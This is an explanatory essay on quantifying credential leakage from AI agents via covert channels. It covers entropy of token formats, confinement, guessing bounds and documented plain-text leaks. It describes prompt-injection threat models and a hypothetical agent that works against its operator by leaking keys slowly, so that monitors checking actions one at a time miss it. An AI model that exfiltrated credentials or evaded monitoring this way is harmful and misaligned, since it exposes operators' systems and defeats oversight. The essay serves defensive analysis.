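# How few covert bits suffice to leak credentials from AI agents

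## Credentials, covert channels and the units of leakage

An AI agent is a language model that can run commands, edit files, call other companies' services and read the results, as well as answer questions. Most of those services require proof of the caller's identity, usually a credential, which is a secret string such as a password, access token, private key or API key. (An API, or application programming interface, lets other programs use a service.) In most cases, anyone who has the string can use it to gain access from any machine until it expires or its issuer revokes it.

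A credential fits on a single line, while the databases it unlocks may run to gigabytes. A program can leak either through a covert channel, which is a route that nobody built to carry information, such as how long the program takes to finish or which of several harmless actions it picks. Computer scientists have studied covert channels since the 1970s. These channels tend to be slow, which is fair protection for a large document but may not protect a key at all. Calculating how slow a channel must be to protect a secret requires one unit that measures both the secret and the channel.

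### How a secret comes to sit beside a stranger's text

Agents hold credentials for dull reasons. They log in to model platforms, databases, business software and cloud services, as Help Net Security's *29 million leaked secrets in 2025* notes, and each of these wants an identity. A conventional application confines its secrets to a secrets manager and a few trusted processes. With an agent, as Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026), in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, point out, the conversation history, the execution logs, the memory store, the generated code and the error messages can all end up with a copy of whatever the model has read. (They work for Corvic AI, which sells a product that keeps credentials away from the model, but the copying happens with or without the product.)

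The path to harm can be broken into five stages. First, someone introduces a reusable secret, perhaps by pasting it into a chat or a tool's configuration. The system then copies it into places designed to keep data. Next, something triggers its disclosure or misuse. Fourth, the secret authorises whatever its privileges allow, which is often a lot. Finally, because the secret is long-lived, an attacker can replay it later, far from the original agent.

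The trigger stage is dangerous because a model can read untrusted text alongside credentials in its context window, the text it takes in at one time. Chauhan and Revankar (2026), in *Caught in the Act(ivation)*, write an agent's context as C = C_pub ∪ C_sec. C_sec contains the credentials the agent needs for legitimate tool calls, and C_pub contains its instructions and possibly web pages, emails or documents from unvetted people. Code-review agents are a common example. The *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a software-security organisation, warns that these agents act on changes proposed by outsiders while they have access to an organisation's secrets. Microsoft (2026) found such a case in a tool that runs Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, inside automated GitHub workflows, where an agent that read untrusted text could also expose the workflow's credentials. Anthropic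 has since fixed the flaw.

### Who could cause a leak

The simplest cause of a leak is carelessness, either by the agent alone or by the agent and a developer together. Kenney and colleagues list ordinary model error among their triggers. The agent writes a key into a file or a log, which then ends up somewhere public. Nobody tries to hide the key, because nobody is waiting to receive it.

In prompt injection, an outside attacker places instructions in material that the agent will read, and the agent follows them. In the threat model of Chauhan and Revankar, the attacker may ask for the credential outright, disguise the request, or spread it over many turns. The attacker may know that monitors are running but cannot alter them, the model or its standing instructions. The attacker must also be able to see some of what the agent does, either as the user, through a web page that influences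 the agent's replies, or through links and other outbound content that the agent produces.

An agent may also work against its own operator, because somebody tampered with it or because training left it with aims that the operator does not share. Evidence on this case is thin. Chauhan and Revankar exclude malicious model providers and compromised runtimes from their study, and the published counts of leaked credentials mostly describe accidents. The case still belongs in the analysis because such an agent would have the most reason to avoid an obvious leak. The number of choices open to an agent limits how much it can leak, and this limit is the same whether a stranger's text or the agent's own aims direct those choices. Motive affects how close the leak comes to the limit.

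### Most known leaks are in plain sight

Most documented credential leaks by agents are not covert. The best-measured example comes from a feature in Claude Code. The program asks permission before it runs most shell commands, and a user can choose "Yes, and don't ask again" to avoid repeated prompts. Claude Code then saves the exact command in a settings file in the project folder, including any password or token the command contained, as GitLab's *How to prevent leaks from Claude Code's 'Don't ask again' file* explains. Claude Code configures the developer's own machine to leave the file out of version control, but that configuration is not copied with the project.

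In November 2026 the security firm Apiiro searched public GitHub repositories for these files. According to iTnews' *"Don't ask again" in Anthropic's Claude Code leaks developer secrets*, it found 104,185 copies, of which 1,122 (about one in 93) held at least one real secret. Those 1,122 copies contained 1,379 distinct secrets, including 379 database passwords, 43 logins for public servers and 23 keys for Amazon's cloud. When Apiiro added older versions of the file, shared settings files and saved agent transcripts, the total rose to 2,539 secrets in 1,994 repositories. Apiiro did not test whether the credentials still worked, but one organisation it warned confirmed that its key had been live.

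GitGuardian, a firm that scans code for secrets, arrived at a much larger figure because it counted everything developers had pushed since January 2025, not just what was still visible. It found 31,088 distinct credentials, 5,343 of which worked when it detected them, according to Infobae's *El asistente de programación de Anthropic dejó contraseñas y claves a la* (2026). The security firm Lakera searched roughly 46,500 published software packages and found 428 copies of the settings file, 33 of them with working credentials, according to TechTalks' *Claude Code is leaking API keys into public package registries* (2026).

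Anthropic and GitGuardian disagree about the cause. Boris Cherny, who heads Claude Code, argued that developers must have created the exposed files by hand, because Claude Code excludes the file when it creates one itself. GitGuardian checked about 3,000 occurrences and, according to Infobae, found every secret inside a rule of exactly the form that the permission prompt writes, which is hard to reconcile with Cherny's explanation. Claude also often took part in publishing the files. Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners’ secrets on GitHub* reports that Claude co-authored the commit (the recorded change) that altered the file in 539 of 1,105 affected repositories.

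These numbers are small compared with credential leakage overall. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) counted 28,649,024 new secrets in public GitHub commits by people and agents during 2025, 34% more than the year before. Of these, 1,275,105 were for AI services. GitGuardian also found 24,008 secrets in configuration files for the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to outside tools, and 2,117 of those were valid. Commits written with Claude Code leaked secrets at a rate of 3.2%, compared with 1.5% across all public commits. GitGuardian cautions against reading this as a simple failure of the tool, because developers still decide what to accept and push. People who build with agents may also connect more services, and so handle more keys, than the average committer.

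Operators have good reason to fix plain leaks before subtler ones, and that work is unfinished. Of Apiiro's 1,122 files, the popular scanner gitleaks flagged 564, TruffleHog flagged 643, and both missed 215. Such tools look for recognisable key formats, but a password in the middle of a command can look like any other word.

An attacker who can get a key in plain text does not need a covert channel. *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels*, a study of computer systems that hold data at several levels of secrecy, makes the same point about a malicious user with a high clearance, who can already compromise the high-level data directly. An operator who blocks unknown destinations and scans every message has dealt with nearly everything in the counts above, but still faces covert leakage, a problem much older than language models.

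### The confinement problem

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes a customer who runs someone else's program, called a service, on their own private data. If the service does its job badly, the customer can complain about the wrong answers, but if it passes the data to the program's owner, there will generally be no sign of the leak. The confinement problem is how to prevent the service from transmitting information to anyone except its caller. An AI agent with a credential in its context is in the position of the service.

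Lampson listed the ways he could think of for a service to leak a customer's data to the service's owner. The service could write to a file that the owner can read, or send the owner a message. It could also signal to another program by locking and unlocking files in a pattern, or by varying its load on the machine so that the other program slows down detectably. Finally, it could encode information in the bill, since the owner must get a copy. Lampson observed that suitably restricting the form of the bill would cut this last leak to "a few bits or tens of bits". That is negligible for a customer worried about whole files, but it matters more for a credential, which holds only tens to a few hundred bits.

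Lampson sorted the routes into storage channels, legitimate channels such as the bill, and covert channels, which are "not intended for information transfer at all". An agent's operator can restrict where data goes, for example by letting the agent write only to the company's own ticket system, and can inspect messages and block any that contain a key. A third kind of control is needed to limit what the agent can convey by choosing among permitted messages. Suppose the agent must mark each ticket with one of four priorities. Even if every ticket goes to an approved place and contains only harmless text, someone who can see the priorities may learn up to two bits from each. Lampson would have classed the ticket as a legitimate channel. This section uses "covert" more broadly and includes the ticket, because nobody intended the priority field to carry information about a password.

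His complete remedy was masking, in which the caller, rather than the confined program, determines everything that goes into the legitimate and covert channels. The caller works out the bill in advance from published rates. The supervisor, the trusted part of the operating system, slows the program down or generates pointless disk activity until the program's visible behaviour matches what the caller specified. Masking is sound in principle but inefficient in practice. According to lecture slides from Purdue University, Steven Lipner replied in 1975 that system designers could close the storage and legitimate channels with little overhead, but that closing the covert channel seemed to carry an unreasonable performance penalty. Masking is even harder to apply to agents, because an agent is of little use if its operator has to fix every action in advance.

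Lampson briefly mentioned a less demanding alternative for customers willing to accept some leakage, which was to bound the capacity of the covert channels. Bounding capacity makes confinement a quantity rather than a yes-or-no property.

### Bit, entropy, mutual information, capacity

Claude Shannon's *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948) measures information without regard to meaning. It treats a message as one selected from a set of possible messages, and takes the logarithm of the size of the set as the natural measure of the selection. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the **bit**. A coin toss has two equally likely results and yields log₂ 2 = 1 bit. A choice from eight equally likely options yields log₂ 8 = 3 bits, the same as three coin tosses. Each extra bit doubles the number of possibilities.

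**Entropy**, written H, extends this to options that are not equally likely. It measures the average unpredictability of a choice, H = Σ p log₂(1/p), where p is the probability of each option and the sum is over all options. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A biased coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.47 bits, because an observer can usually guess the result. On the menu of eight, a diner who orders the soup nine times in ten and otherwise picks evenly among the rest has an entropy of about 0.75 bits instead of 3. If an issuer draws a credential uniformly from 2^H possible strings, the credential has exactly H bits of entropy, regardless of its length in characters.

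**Mutual information** measures how much one thing reveals about another. If S is the secret and Y is what an observer sees, then I(S;Y) = H(S) − H(S|Y), the uncertainty about S before seeing Y minus the average uncertainty that remains afterwards. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin out of sight and reports the result. The report conveys 1 bit if the reporter is always right, about 0.53 bits if they are right nine times in ten, and none if they answer at random. In the menu example, learning only that the diner chose from the top four options reduces the uncertainty from 3 bits to 2.

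**Capacity** is the most information that a channel can carry reliably, per use or per second. In Shannon's simplest example, a teletype with 32 symbols carries 5 bits per symbol, or 5n bits per second at n symbols per second. For any noiseless channel, he counted N(T), the number of different signals of duration T that the channel allows, and defined capacity as the limit of log N(T)/T as T grows. An agent that makes one free choice a minute from eight options has a capacity of 3 bits a minute, or 180 an hour. An agent that does its job honestly conveys far less than this maximum about its credentials. Noise lowers capacity but seldom reduces it to zero. The coin reporter who errs one time in ten can still convey about 0.53 bits per toss, and Lampson noted that a program can leak information through even a faint effect on the system's performance, given a suitable encoding, though perhaps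 very slowly.

The same counting works for a whole period of an agent's activity. A transcript is everything an outside observer can see of the agent's actions over that period. If the observer could tell N transcripts apart, the leaked bits, L = log₂ N, are an upper limit on what the actions conveyed about any secret. This is because the mutual information I(S;Y) between the secret S and the transcript Y cannot exceed the entropy of Y, which cannot exceed log₂ N. The limit holds for every encoding, including those the defender has never thought of, but only if the count covers everything the observer sees. A count that leaves out the timing of actions, for example, will be too low. Lampson doubted that there was any rigorous way to identify every channel in a system of even moderate complexity.

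Processing a transcript afterwards cannot add information about a secret. If an agent's actions conveyed 3 bits about a key, an attacker cannot extract a fourth from them through decryption, statistical analysis or more computing power. The attacker can still learn more by trying candidate keys against the live service, but that information comes from the service's responses.

Covert channels threaten credentials in particular because credentials are small and agents take many actions, most of which leave them some choice. Suppose an agent holds a 128-bit key, and each of its actions lets an observer distinguish two permitted alternatives, which conveys 1 bit. The agent could then leak the whole key in 128 actions. If noise and the demands of the task reduce the rate to a tenth of a bit per action, it would need 1,280 actions, which a busy agent may complete in days or less. At that rate,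 a one-megabyte document, which holds up to 8 million bits, would take up to 80 million actions. An operator could therefore reasonably ignore the channel as a threat to the document, but it may still be fast enough to leak the key to the archive where the document is stored. A monitor that checks actions one at a time may find very little, because each of the 1,280 actions may be permitted, correctly addressed and free of any secret text.

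## How many bits a credential contains

An agent that covertly leaks a credential has to convey only the part that the receiver could not work out alone, which is often much shorter than the full string. If an issuer picks each of n characters independently and uniformly from an alphabet of A symbols, the string has an entropy of H = n × log₂ A bits. Each character then carries 3.32 bits if it is a decimal digit, 4 bits if it is a hexadecimal digit (0–9 and a–f), 5.95 bits if it comes from the 62 letters and digits, and 6 bits if it comes from Base64, a common 64-symbol encoding.

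The formula applies only to characters the issuer picked at random. OWASP's *Insufficient Session ID Length* gives the example of a website that uses session identifiers, the strings that keep a user logged in, such as DECAFBAD12345678 and DECAFBAD87654321. Sixteen random hexadecimal digits would hold 64 bits, but the first eight digits of these identifiers never change, so each identifier holds at most 32 bits.

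Public identifiers inflate a credential's length in the same way. A long-term key for Amazon's cloud consists of a 20-character access key ID and a 40-character secret access key. A program needs both to log in, but the ID works like a username. It isn't secret, and an attacker may well have it already.

### A GitHub token, character by character

A GitHub personal access token lets a program act on GitHub as the user who created it. The classic format is 40 characters long, and GitHub has explained its design.

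| Characters | Content | Entropy in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | "gh", for GitHub | 0 |
| 3 | "p", for personal access token | 0 |
| 4 | an underscore | 0 |
| 5–34 | thirty random letters and digits | 30 × 5.954 ≈ 178.6 |
| 35–40 | a checksum | 0 |

Treating all 40 characters of GitHub's newer format as random would give 238 bits, about 60 too many. The older format had no prefix or checksum, and its 40 hexadecimal digits gave 160 bits at 4 bits each. The newer format therefore has ten fewer random characters but 18 more bits.

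The checksum is a 32-bit number that lets a scanner tell a real token from a lookalike without consulting GitHub's database. It takes six characters because five letters and digits have only about 916 million combinations, too few for the 4.3 billion values of a 32-bit number. The source code of *keyhog-scanner 0.5.39*, a third-party scanning tool, shows that the checksum depends only on the thirty random characters, so anyone who has those can calculate the last six.

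The checksum is still not safe to publish. Although it adds nothing to the secret, an observer who sees only the last six characters learns up to 32 bits about the other thirty, which leaves about 147 bits unknown.

The fixed characters help defenders detect credentials leaked in plain text. GitHub expected the prefix alone to reduce the false-positive rate of its secret scanning to 0.5%. The fixed characters don't slow a covert leak, because the receiver can supply the prefix and checksum.

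### Long tokens with short secrets behind them

GitHub's installation tokens, which begin with "ghs_", give automated software access to GitHub, including the workflows in which some coding agents run. In April GitHub (2026) began replacing the 40-character version with one of about 520 characters. The new version contains a JSON Web Token, or JWT, which carries GitHub's signature and details such as the application and installation the token is for. A follow-up notice from GitHub (2026) calls the old tokens stateful, meaning that the issuer looks the string up in its records, and the new ones stateless, meaning that the issuer checks the signature on the details in the token.

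Stored as text, 520 characters take up 4,160 bits, but much of that text describes the token. An attacker may know or be able to guess the application's number, the installation and the approximate time of issue, but cannot produce the signature. Common signatures are 256, 512 or 2,048 bits long, depending on the algorithm. GitHub made the change for speed and reliability, but it could also slow a leak. A covert channel could take about eleven times as long to convey a token with a 2,048-bit signature as the 178 random bits of a personal access token.

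In one widespread scheme, the issuer uses the same key, often 256 bits long, to sign tokens and to check them. Anyone who has this key can produce valid tokens for any user, so leaking it would be worse than leaking any number of signed tokens. GitHub's signing keys stay with GitHub, but many smaller applications sign their own tokens and keep the key in a configuration file, where a coding agent working on the application may read it.

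A phone app generates each six-digit one-time code from a stored key and, usually, the current time. NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, a chapter of the US standards institute's login guideline SP 800-63B, requires that key to have at least 112 bits of strength and a time-based code to change at least every two minutes. An agent that leaks one code reveals 20 bits, and the code soon expires, but an attacker who has the key can calculate every later code.

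### What the standards require

The OAuth 2.0 standard lets a user give one program access to their account on another service without sharing a password. Hardt (2012), in *OAuth 2.0*, requires that an attacker have at most a 2⁻¹²⁸ chance of guessing a generated token, and recommends at most 2⁻¹⁶⁰. One guess at a uniformly random string of H bits succeeds with probability 2⁻ᴴ, so these limits correspond to 128 and 160 random bits. GitHub's old 160-bit format met the recommendation exactly. Hardt applies the limits only to secrets that people are not meant to handle, and tells servers to protect passwords by other means.

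Compliance is hard to test from the outside, because entropy is a property of the process that generates tokens and a tester sees only the tokens. In *128 bits of entropy cannot give probability of guessing below 2^-160*, a discussion among people who work on a related login standard, one participant describes a test suite that fails any implementation whose tokens are shorter than 21 characters or have a measured entropy below 96 bits. The testers set the entropy threshold well under 128 bits to avoid failing good implementations through measurement error. A bad implementation can also pass. For example, a program that encrypted 1, 2, 3 and so on with a fixed key would produce tokens that look random, but anyone with the key could predict all of them.

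NIST's *Session Management* sets a lower minimum for the secrets of logged-in sessions than Hardt does for tokens. Session secrets must be at least 64 bits long and come from an approved random generator. One-time codes may be as short as six decimal digits, which is a million possibilities, or 19.9 bits. Because a code under 64 bits can't withstand unlimited guessing, NIST requires the service to limit wrong attempts, normally to 100 in a row.

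Some services have used UUIDs as credentials. A UUID is a 128-bit label that programs use to name things without coordinating. Version 4 UUIDs are random except for six bits that mark the version and layout, which leaves 122 random bits. Written out, a UUID has 36 characters, four of them hyphens. Access tokens for npm, a registry of JavaScript packages, followed the UUID pattern until npm's owner, GitHub (2021), moved them to its own format. If the old tokens were version 4, they fell six bits short of the OAuth minimum. A single guess would then be 64 times more likely to succeed than OAuth permits, but still hopeless in practice.

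### Passwords that people choose

NIST requires a password to have at least 15 characters when it is the only proof of identity. Fifteen characters drawn at random from the 95 printable ones on an English keyboard would hold 98.5 bits, but people do not choose at random. NIST's *Strength of Passwords* gives the example of a user who would have picked "password" but picks "Password1!" when a site requires a capital letter, a digit and a symbol. An attacker would try that password early, even though the formula for random strings gives its ten characters 66 bits.

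In *The science of guessing* (2012), Joseph Bonneau worked with Yahoo! to analyse the passwords of almost 70 million users without seeing any of them. The collection system scrambled each password with a secret key, which the researchers destroyed before the analysis. Bonneau could tell how many users shared a password but not what it was. Those frequencies are enough to calculate how well an attacker would do if they knew which passwords were most common and tried them in that order.

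To express the result in bits, Bonneau asked how many equally likely secrets would be needed to resist the same attack as well as the passwords did. According to the University of Cambridge, where he did the work, one per cent of the passwords could be guessed within ten attempts. Ten guesses would also succeed one per cent of the time against a secret chosen at random from 1,000 equally likely possibilities, so the passwords resisted this attack about as well as a 10-bit secret (log₂ 1,000 ≈ 10).

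Bonneau estimated that passwords provide fewer than 10 bits of security against an attacker who tries a few guesses on each of many accounts, and about 20 bits against one who has stolen a file of scrambled passwords and can test guesses at leisure. His summary, *The science of password guessing* (Light Blue Touchpaper, 2012), gives 5–10 bits for the first attack and 15–25 bits for an attacker who wants to break into half of the accounts. The estimates hardly varied between groups of users. Registering a payment card made no more difference than age or nationality, and speakers of unrelated languages picked the same weak passwords.

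A uniformly random key has the same number of bits however long the attacker persists, but the number for a password depends on how many guesses the attacker makes, because early guesses catch the popular choices and later ones catch progressively fewer. Averages can therefore mislead badly. In a 2009 leak of 32 million passwords from the gaming site RockYou, slightly more than twenty users appeared to have 128-bit random strings as passwords. These alone raised the average number of guesses per password above 2¹⁰⁶, even though most of the other passwords were weak.

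Bonneau rejects Shannon entropy as a measure of password strength because it corresponds to the average number of questions of the form "is the password in this set?" needed to identify a password, whereas an attacker at a login page can test only one password at a time. A covert channel can carry the answers to such questions about sets, one per bit, so Shannon entropy is the right measure of what the channel must carry, even though it is a poor guide to guessing. Shannon entropy and guessing difficulty agree for a random key but can differ widely for a password. Bonneau considers the Shannon entropy of passwords impossible to estimate from any realistic sample because so many passwords are rare. But if half of all users choose from a list of about a million passwords, as his figures roughly imply, an agent could identify any password on that list with 20 bits.

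Later research has refined the method and produced better password guessers. *Towards a Rigorous Statistical Analysis of Empirical Password Datasets* (2021) covers eight collections of passwords, including those from Yahoo! and RockYou. For each, it derives upper and lower limits on the share of passwords that an attacker could crack within a given number of guesses, and caps the probability that each limit is wrong. It then compares these limits with the performance of actual cracking models, each of which shows only what one attacker can do. A better-informed attacker may need fewer guesses. *PassGPT+* (2026) reports that a password guesser built on a pretrained language model significantly outperformed PassGPT, an earlier model that learned password patterns from scratch.

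These studies mostly concern ordinary people's website accounts, and the passwords that agents hold may be stronger. A developer can have a password manager generate a database password, and the formula for random strings then applies. The 379 database passwords that Apiiro found in Claude Code's settings files probably included both human-chosen and generated passwords, though nobody has published a breakdown.

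Agents also create passwords themselves. Irregular's *Vibe Password Generation* tested models from the GPT, Claude and Gemini families and found that all of them wrote weak passwords when asked for strong ones. According to VPNCentral's *LLM-Generated Passwords Show Predictability, Repetition, and Low Entropy Flaws*, Claude Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026, produced only 30 different passwords in 50 attempts, and one of them came up 18 times. Irregular estimated the strength of the model's 16-character passwords at 27 bits, compared with 98 bits for passwords from a secure random generator. The effective figure may be even lower against an attacker who knows which model wrote the password. If the most common password really does appear 36% of the time, the attacker's first guess is as likely to succeed as it would be against a random secret of about 1.5 bits. An agent can avoid this problem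 by calling the operating system's random generator.

### The formats side by side

| Credential | Written length | Bits | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-digit one-time code | 6 digits | 19.9 | shortest code that NIST permits |
| Password chosen by a person | about 8 characters on average in the RockYou leak | under 10 to about 20, as resistance to guessing | Bonneau |
| Shortest permitted session secret | 16 hexadecimal digits | 64 | NIST |
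| Version-4 UUID | 36 characters | 122 | 128 bits less 6 fixed ones |
| 128-bit access token | 32 hexadecimal digits or 22 Base64 characters | 128 | minimum set by Hardt |
| GitHub personal access token | 40 characters | 178 | GitHub |
| Amazon secret access key | 40 characters | at most 240 | 40 × 6, if every character is random |
| 256-bit private key | 64 hexadecimal digits | 256 | size of the random number |

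Every figure except the password's holds only if a sound random number generator produced the credential. A faulty generator lowers the entropy without changing how the credential looks.

### Secrets that an attacker can rebuild from a part

The characters of a random token are independent, so someone who learns fifteen of the thirty random characters in a GitHub token knows nothing about the other fifteen, apart from what the checksum reveals. Private keys have more structure, and for some of them a fraction of the key is enough to recover the rest.

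In RSA, a long-established system for encryption and signatures, the owner picks two large secret prime numbers, p and q, and publishes their product, N = p × q, along with a second number, e. Multiplying the primes is easy, but nobody knows a practical way to recover them from a large enough N. With the usual 2,048-bit N, each prime has 1,024 bits. The private key file, which holds both primes, a secret exponent d and several precomputed values that speed up the arithmetic, is about 1,200 bytes, or 9,500 bits.

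Most of a 2,048-bit RSA private key file is redundant. Anyone who has the prime p can divide the public modulus N by it to get the other prime, q, then calculate the private exponent d and everything else in the file, so 1,024 bits suffice. In 1996 the mathematician Don Coppersmith showed that about half of those bits are enough. An attacker who knows the leading half of p can write p = p₀ + x, where p₀ is known and x is an unknown number of at most 512 bits. Because p divides N and x is small compared with N, Coppersmith's method can find x without trying the possibilities one by one. Slightly more than 512 bits, around a twentieth of the file, are therefore enough to recover the whole key. Boneh, Durfee and Frankel showed in 1998 that the last quarter of the bits of d, again about 512, also suffices when the public exponent e is small, as it usually is. Cryptographers call leaks of this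 kind partial key exposure.

Elliptic-curve keys, the usual kind of 256-bit private key, are more compact and lack this kind of redundancy. But the best known attacks take roughly the square root of the number of possible keys in steps, so breaking a 256-bit key takes about 2¹²⁸ steps. If the leading 128 bits leak, 2¹²⁸ candidates remain, and an attacker can search them in about 2⁶⁴ steps.

For both kinds of key, the public key determines the private key. In information-theoretic terms, an observer who has the public key has no uncertainty about the private one and lacks only the computing power to derive it. The 256 bits in the table are what a channel would have to carry to send the private key in full.

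### Beside a document or a set of model weights

A 128-bit credential occupies 16 bytes. The one-megabyte document in the earlier example is 62,500 times larger. A terabyte, roughly the size of a language model with 500 billion parameters stored at two bytes each, is 62.5 billion times larger. GitGuardian counted 28.6 million secrets in public GitHub commits during 2025. At 178 bits each, they would all fit into about 640 megabytes, less than a thousandth of a terabyte.

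At one leaked bit per second, a 128-bit credential takes just over two minutes to leak, and a terabyte of model weights takes about 250,000 years. Even if the weights were compressed tenfold, they would take 25,000 years. Limits designed to protect model weights can therefore be far too loose for credentials. If an operator capped leakage at 25,000 bits per second so that stealing the terabyte would take ten years, nearly 200 credentials could still leak every second.

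## From leaked bits to the chance of guessing the credential

An attacker who has received part of a key has to guess the rest. For a uniformly random key, three numbers limit how often the guess can succeed: the key's entropy H, the leaked bits L, and the guess allowance G, which is the number of candidate keys the attacker can test before someone stops them or their computing power runs out. The chance of success is at most

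G × 2^(L−H).

The proof needs only counting, and a bicycle lock is enough to show how it works.

### Counting the keys that an attacker can recover

Suppose the owner of a three-digit lock picks one of its 1,000 combinations at random. An accomplice who knows the combination can wave one of ten flags, and a thief who sees the flag has time for three tries. Any plan they agree on beforehand amounts to a list of three combinations for each flag, so the ten lists hold at most 30 combinations. The thief can succeed only if the owner's combination is on one of these lists, which happens at most 3% of the time. The pair can reach 3% by using the flag to signal the first digit, which leaves the thief three tries at 100 combinations.

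The argument for a credential has the same steps:

1. The issuer draws the key uniformly from 2^H possibilities, so each has probability 2^(−H).
2. An observer can tell apart at most 2^L transcripts.
3. For each transcript, the attacker has a list of at most G keys to try. Waiting for each guess to fail before choosing the next does not lengthen the list, because the attacker learns nothing from a failed guess except that it failed.
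4. All the lists together hold at most G × 2^L keys.
5. The attacker can succeed only if the real key is on one of the lists. The chance of that is at most G × 2^L ÷ 2^H, which is G × 2^(L−H).

The limit also applies to an agent that acts randomly, because such an agent is in effect picking one of many fixed plans at random. The limit holds for every fixed plan, so it holds for the average over them. The same reasoning applies if the agent and the attacker agreed on a secret code in advance.

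Suppose an agent leaks 68 bits about a 128-bit key, and the attacker can test 2^40 candidates, about 1.1 trillion. Each of the 2^68 possible leaked messages gives the attacker a list of at most 2^40 keys to try. Together the lists hold at most 2^108 of the 2^128 possible keys, so the chance of success is at most 2^(−20), slightly less than one in a million. Leaking one more bit or testing twice as many candidates would double that limit.

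The limit on this attacker's chance of guessing the 128-bit key reaches 1 at 88 leaked bits. An agent can reach that limit by sending the first 88 bits of the key, because the attacker can then test all 2^40 remaining keys. This matters to a defender because a channel too slow to carry all 128 bits before the key expires may still be fast enough to carry 88.

A similar rule applies to passwords that people choose, even though these are not uniformly distributed. Leaking L bits multiplies the chance that the attacker's best G guesses include the password by at most 2^L. In Bonneau's Yahoo! data, ten guesses were enough to guess one per cent of passwords. Three leaked bits could raise that to at most eight per cent.

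### Guessing online and offline

The value of G depends mostly on where the attacker tests the guesses. In online guessing, the attacker submits each candidate to the real service, which can count the failures and lock the account. Under NIST's usual limit of 100 consecutive wrong attempts, G is 100, or about 2^6.6. In offline guessing, the attacker checks candidates on their own machine against data such as a stolen file of scrambled passwords, the public half of a key pair, or a token that the issuer signed with the key being guessed. Nobody sees these tests, and only computing power limits them. At a billion tests per second, one machine would test 2^40 candidates in about 18 minutes.

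For a 128-bit key, the highest possible chance of success is:

| Leaked bits | 100 online guesses | 2^40 offline guesses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 3 × 10^36 | 1 in 3 × 10^26 |
| 68 | 1 in 10^16 | 1 in a million |
| 78 | 1 in 11 trillion | 1 in 1,000 |
| 88 | 1 in 11 billion | certain |
| 108 | 1 in 10,500 | certain |
| 122 | certain | certain |

Most API keys belong in the online column, because an outsider can test a guess only by submitting it to the issuer, which looks the string up in its own records. But a service without a lockout can allow far more than 100 guesses. At 1,000 attempts per second throughout a key's 90-day lifetime, an attacker could make 7.8 billion guesses, or about 2^33, and 95 leaked bits would then be enough to recover a 128-bit key.

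Even a small leak can make a short secret much easier to guess. An attacker with 100 guesses at a six-digit code has a one in 10,000 chance of success even if nothing leaks, and ten leaked bits can raise that to about one in ten.

### Why an average can hide the danger

The bound uses L, which comes from counting transcripts. Much of the research on leakage has instead used mutual information, the average amount by which an observation reduces the Shannon entropy of a secret. Smith (2009), in *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow*, described this as an emerging consensus and argued against it. An operator should be able to tell how much danger a secret is in from the number of bits a program leaks. Mutual information does not allow this when an attacker sees the program's output and has one guess.

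Smith's examples are short programs that read a secret number and produce a public output. He stated them for secrets of various sizes, and the versions below use a 128-bit key.

| What the program outputs | Leakage as mutual information | Chance of guessing the key in one try | Leakage as min-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole key if its last three bits are all 0, otherwise the number 1 | 16.2 bits | 1 in 8 | 125 bits |
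| The last 17 bits of the key | 17 bits | 1 in 2^111 | 17 bits |
| All of the key except its last three bits | 125 bits | 1 in 8 | 125 bits |

The program that outputs 17 bits of the key leaks slightly more, measured by mutual information, than the one that sometimes outputs the whole key. But the first leaves the key practically unguessable, while the second reveals it one time in eight. Mutual information is an average, so a one-in-eight chance of leaking all 128 bits adds about as much to it as a certain leak of 16 bits.

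Smith defined the **vulnerability** of a secret as the probability of its most likely value, which is the chance that an attacker's best single guess is right. The **min-entropy** is the base-2 logarithm of 1 divided by the vulnerability. A uniform 128-bit key has a vulnerability of 2^(−128) and a min-entropy of 128 bits, the same as its Shannon entropy. A secret that takes one value half the time has a min-entropy of only 1 bit, however many other values are possible. Once the attacker has seen an output, the vulnerability is the chance that their best guess is right, averaged over all outputs. The leakage is the drop in min-entropy from before the attacker sees the output to after.

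For a uniform key and a program that makes no random choices, Smith proved that the vulnerability after the output (the probability of guessing the key in one try) equals the number of possible outputs divided by the number of possible keys. The leakage is then the logarithm of the number of outputs, which is L. He also noted that m guesses are at most m times as likely to succeed as the best single guess. In this case, G guesses therefore succeed with probability at most G × 2^(L−H).

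An agent can produce the same distortion by leaking rarely. Suppose an agent reveals a whole 128-bit key in 1% of its runs, chosen at random, and reveals nothing in the rest. Its mutual information is 0.01 × 128 = 1.28 bits per run. With 1.28 in place of L in the bound, the chance of a correct guess would appear to be about one in 10^38. In fact the attacker gets the key in 1% of runs, and has a 63% chance of getting it at least once in a hundred runs. The min-entropy leakage is 121.4 bits, which leaves 6.6 bits of protection, equivalent to a one-in-a-hundred guess. Counting transcripts gives L = 128, because the agent can send any key, and the bound then correctly guarantees no protection.

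Min-entropy also has limits, because it assigns the same 125 bits to a program that outputs the whole key one time in eight and to one that always withholds three bits. With eight guesses, an attacker always finds the key if the program withholds three bits, but only about one time in eight if it sometimes outputs the whole key. Smith pointed out that the program that sometimes outputs the whole key may be worse if a wrong guess would set off an alert, because the attacker knows when they have the key and can avoid guessing until then. An attacker trying a stolen API key on a closely watched login page is in this position.

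Researchers have not entirely settled which measure is better. *Quantitative Information Flow under Generic Leakage Functions and Adaptive Adversaries* refers to a long-standing debate over the two, and Smith (2011) repeated in *Quantifying information flow using min-entropy* that Shannon's measures give unsatisfactory guarantees. As with passwords, Shannon's measures show how much information a channel must carry, but an operator trying to protect a key needs to know the chance that an attacker will guess it.

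Counting transcripts also gives a limit that does not depend on how the issuer chose the secret. *Compositional security and collateral leakage* (2016) uses min-capacity, the most min-entropy that a system could leak under any distribution of the secret. Min-capacity never exceeds the logarithm of the number of distinguishable outputs. The paper's main example is an encryption routine that leaks part of the pattern of its calculations and so reveals something about a private key. The min-capacity limits the leakage about that key and about any other secret correlated with it, even if nobody knows what the correlation is. So if a developer derived a staging password from a production password, one count of an agent's transcripts limits the leakage about both.

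### Adding up leakage over many rounds

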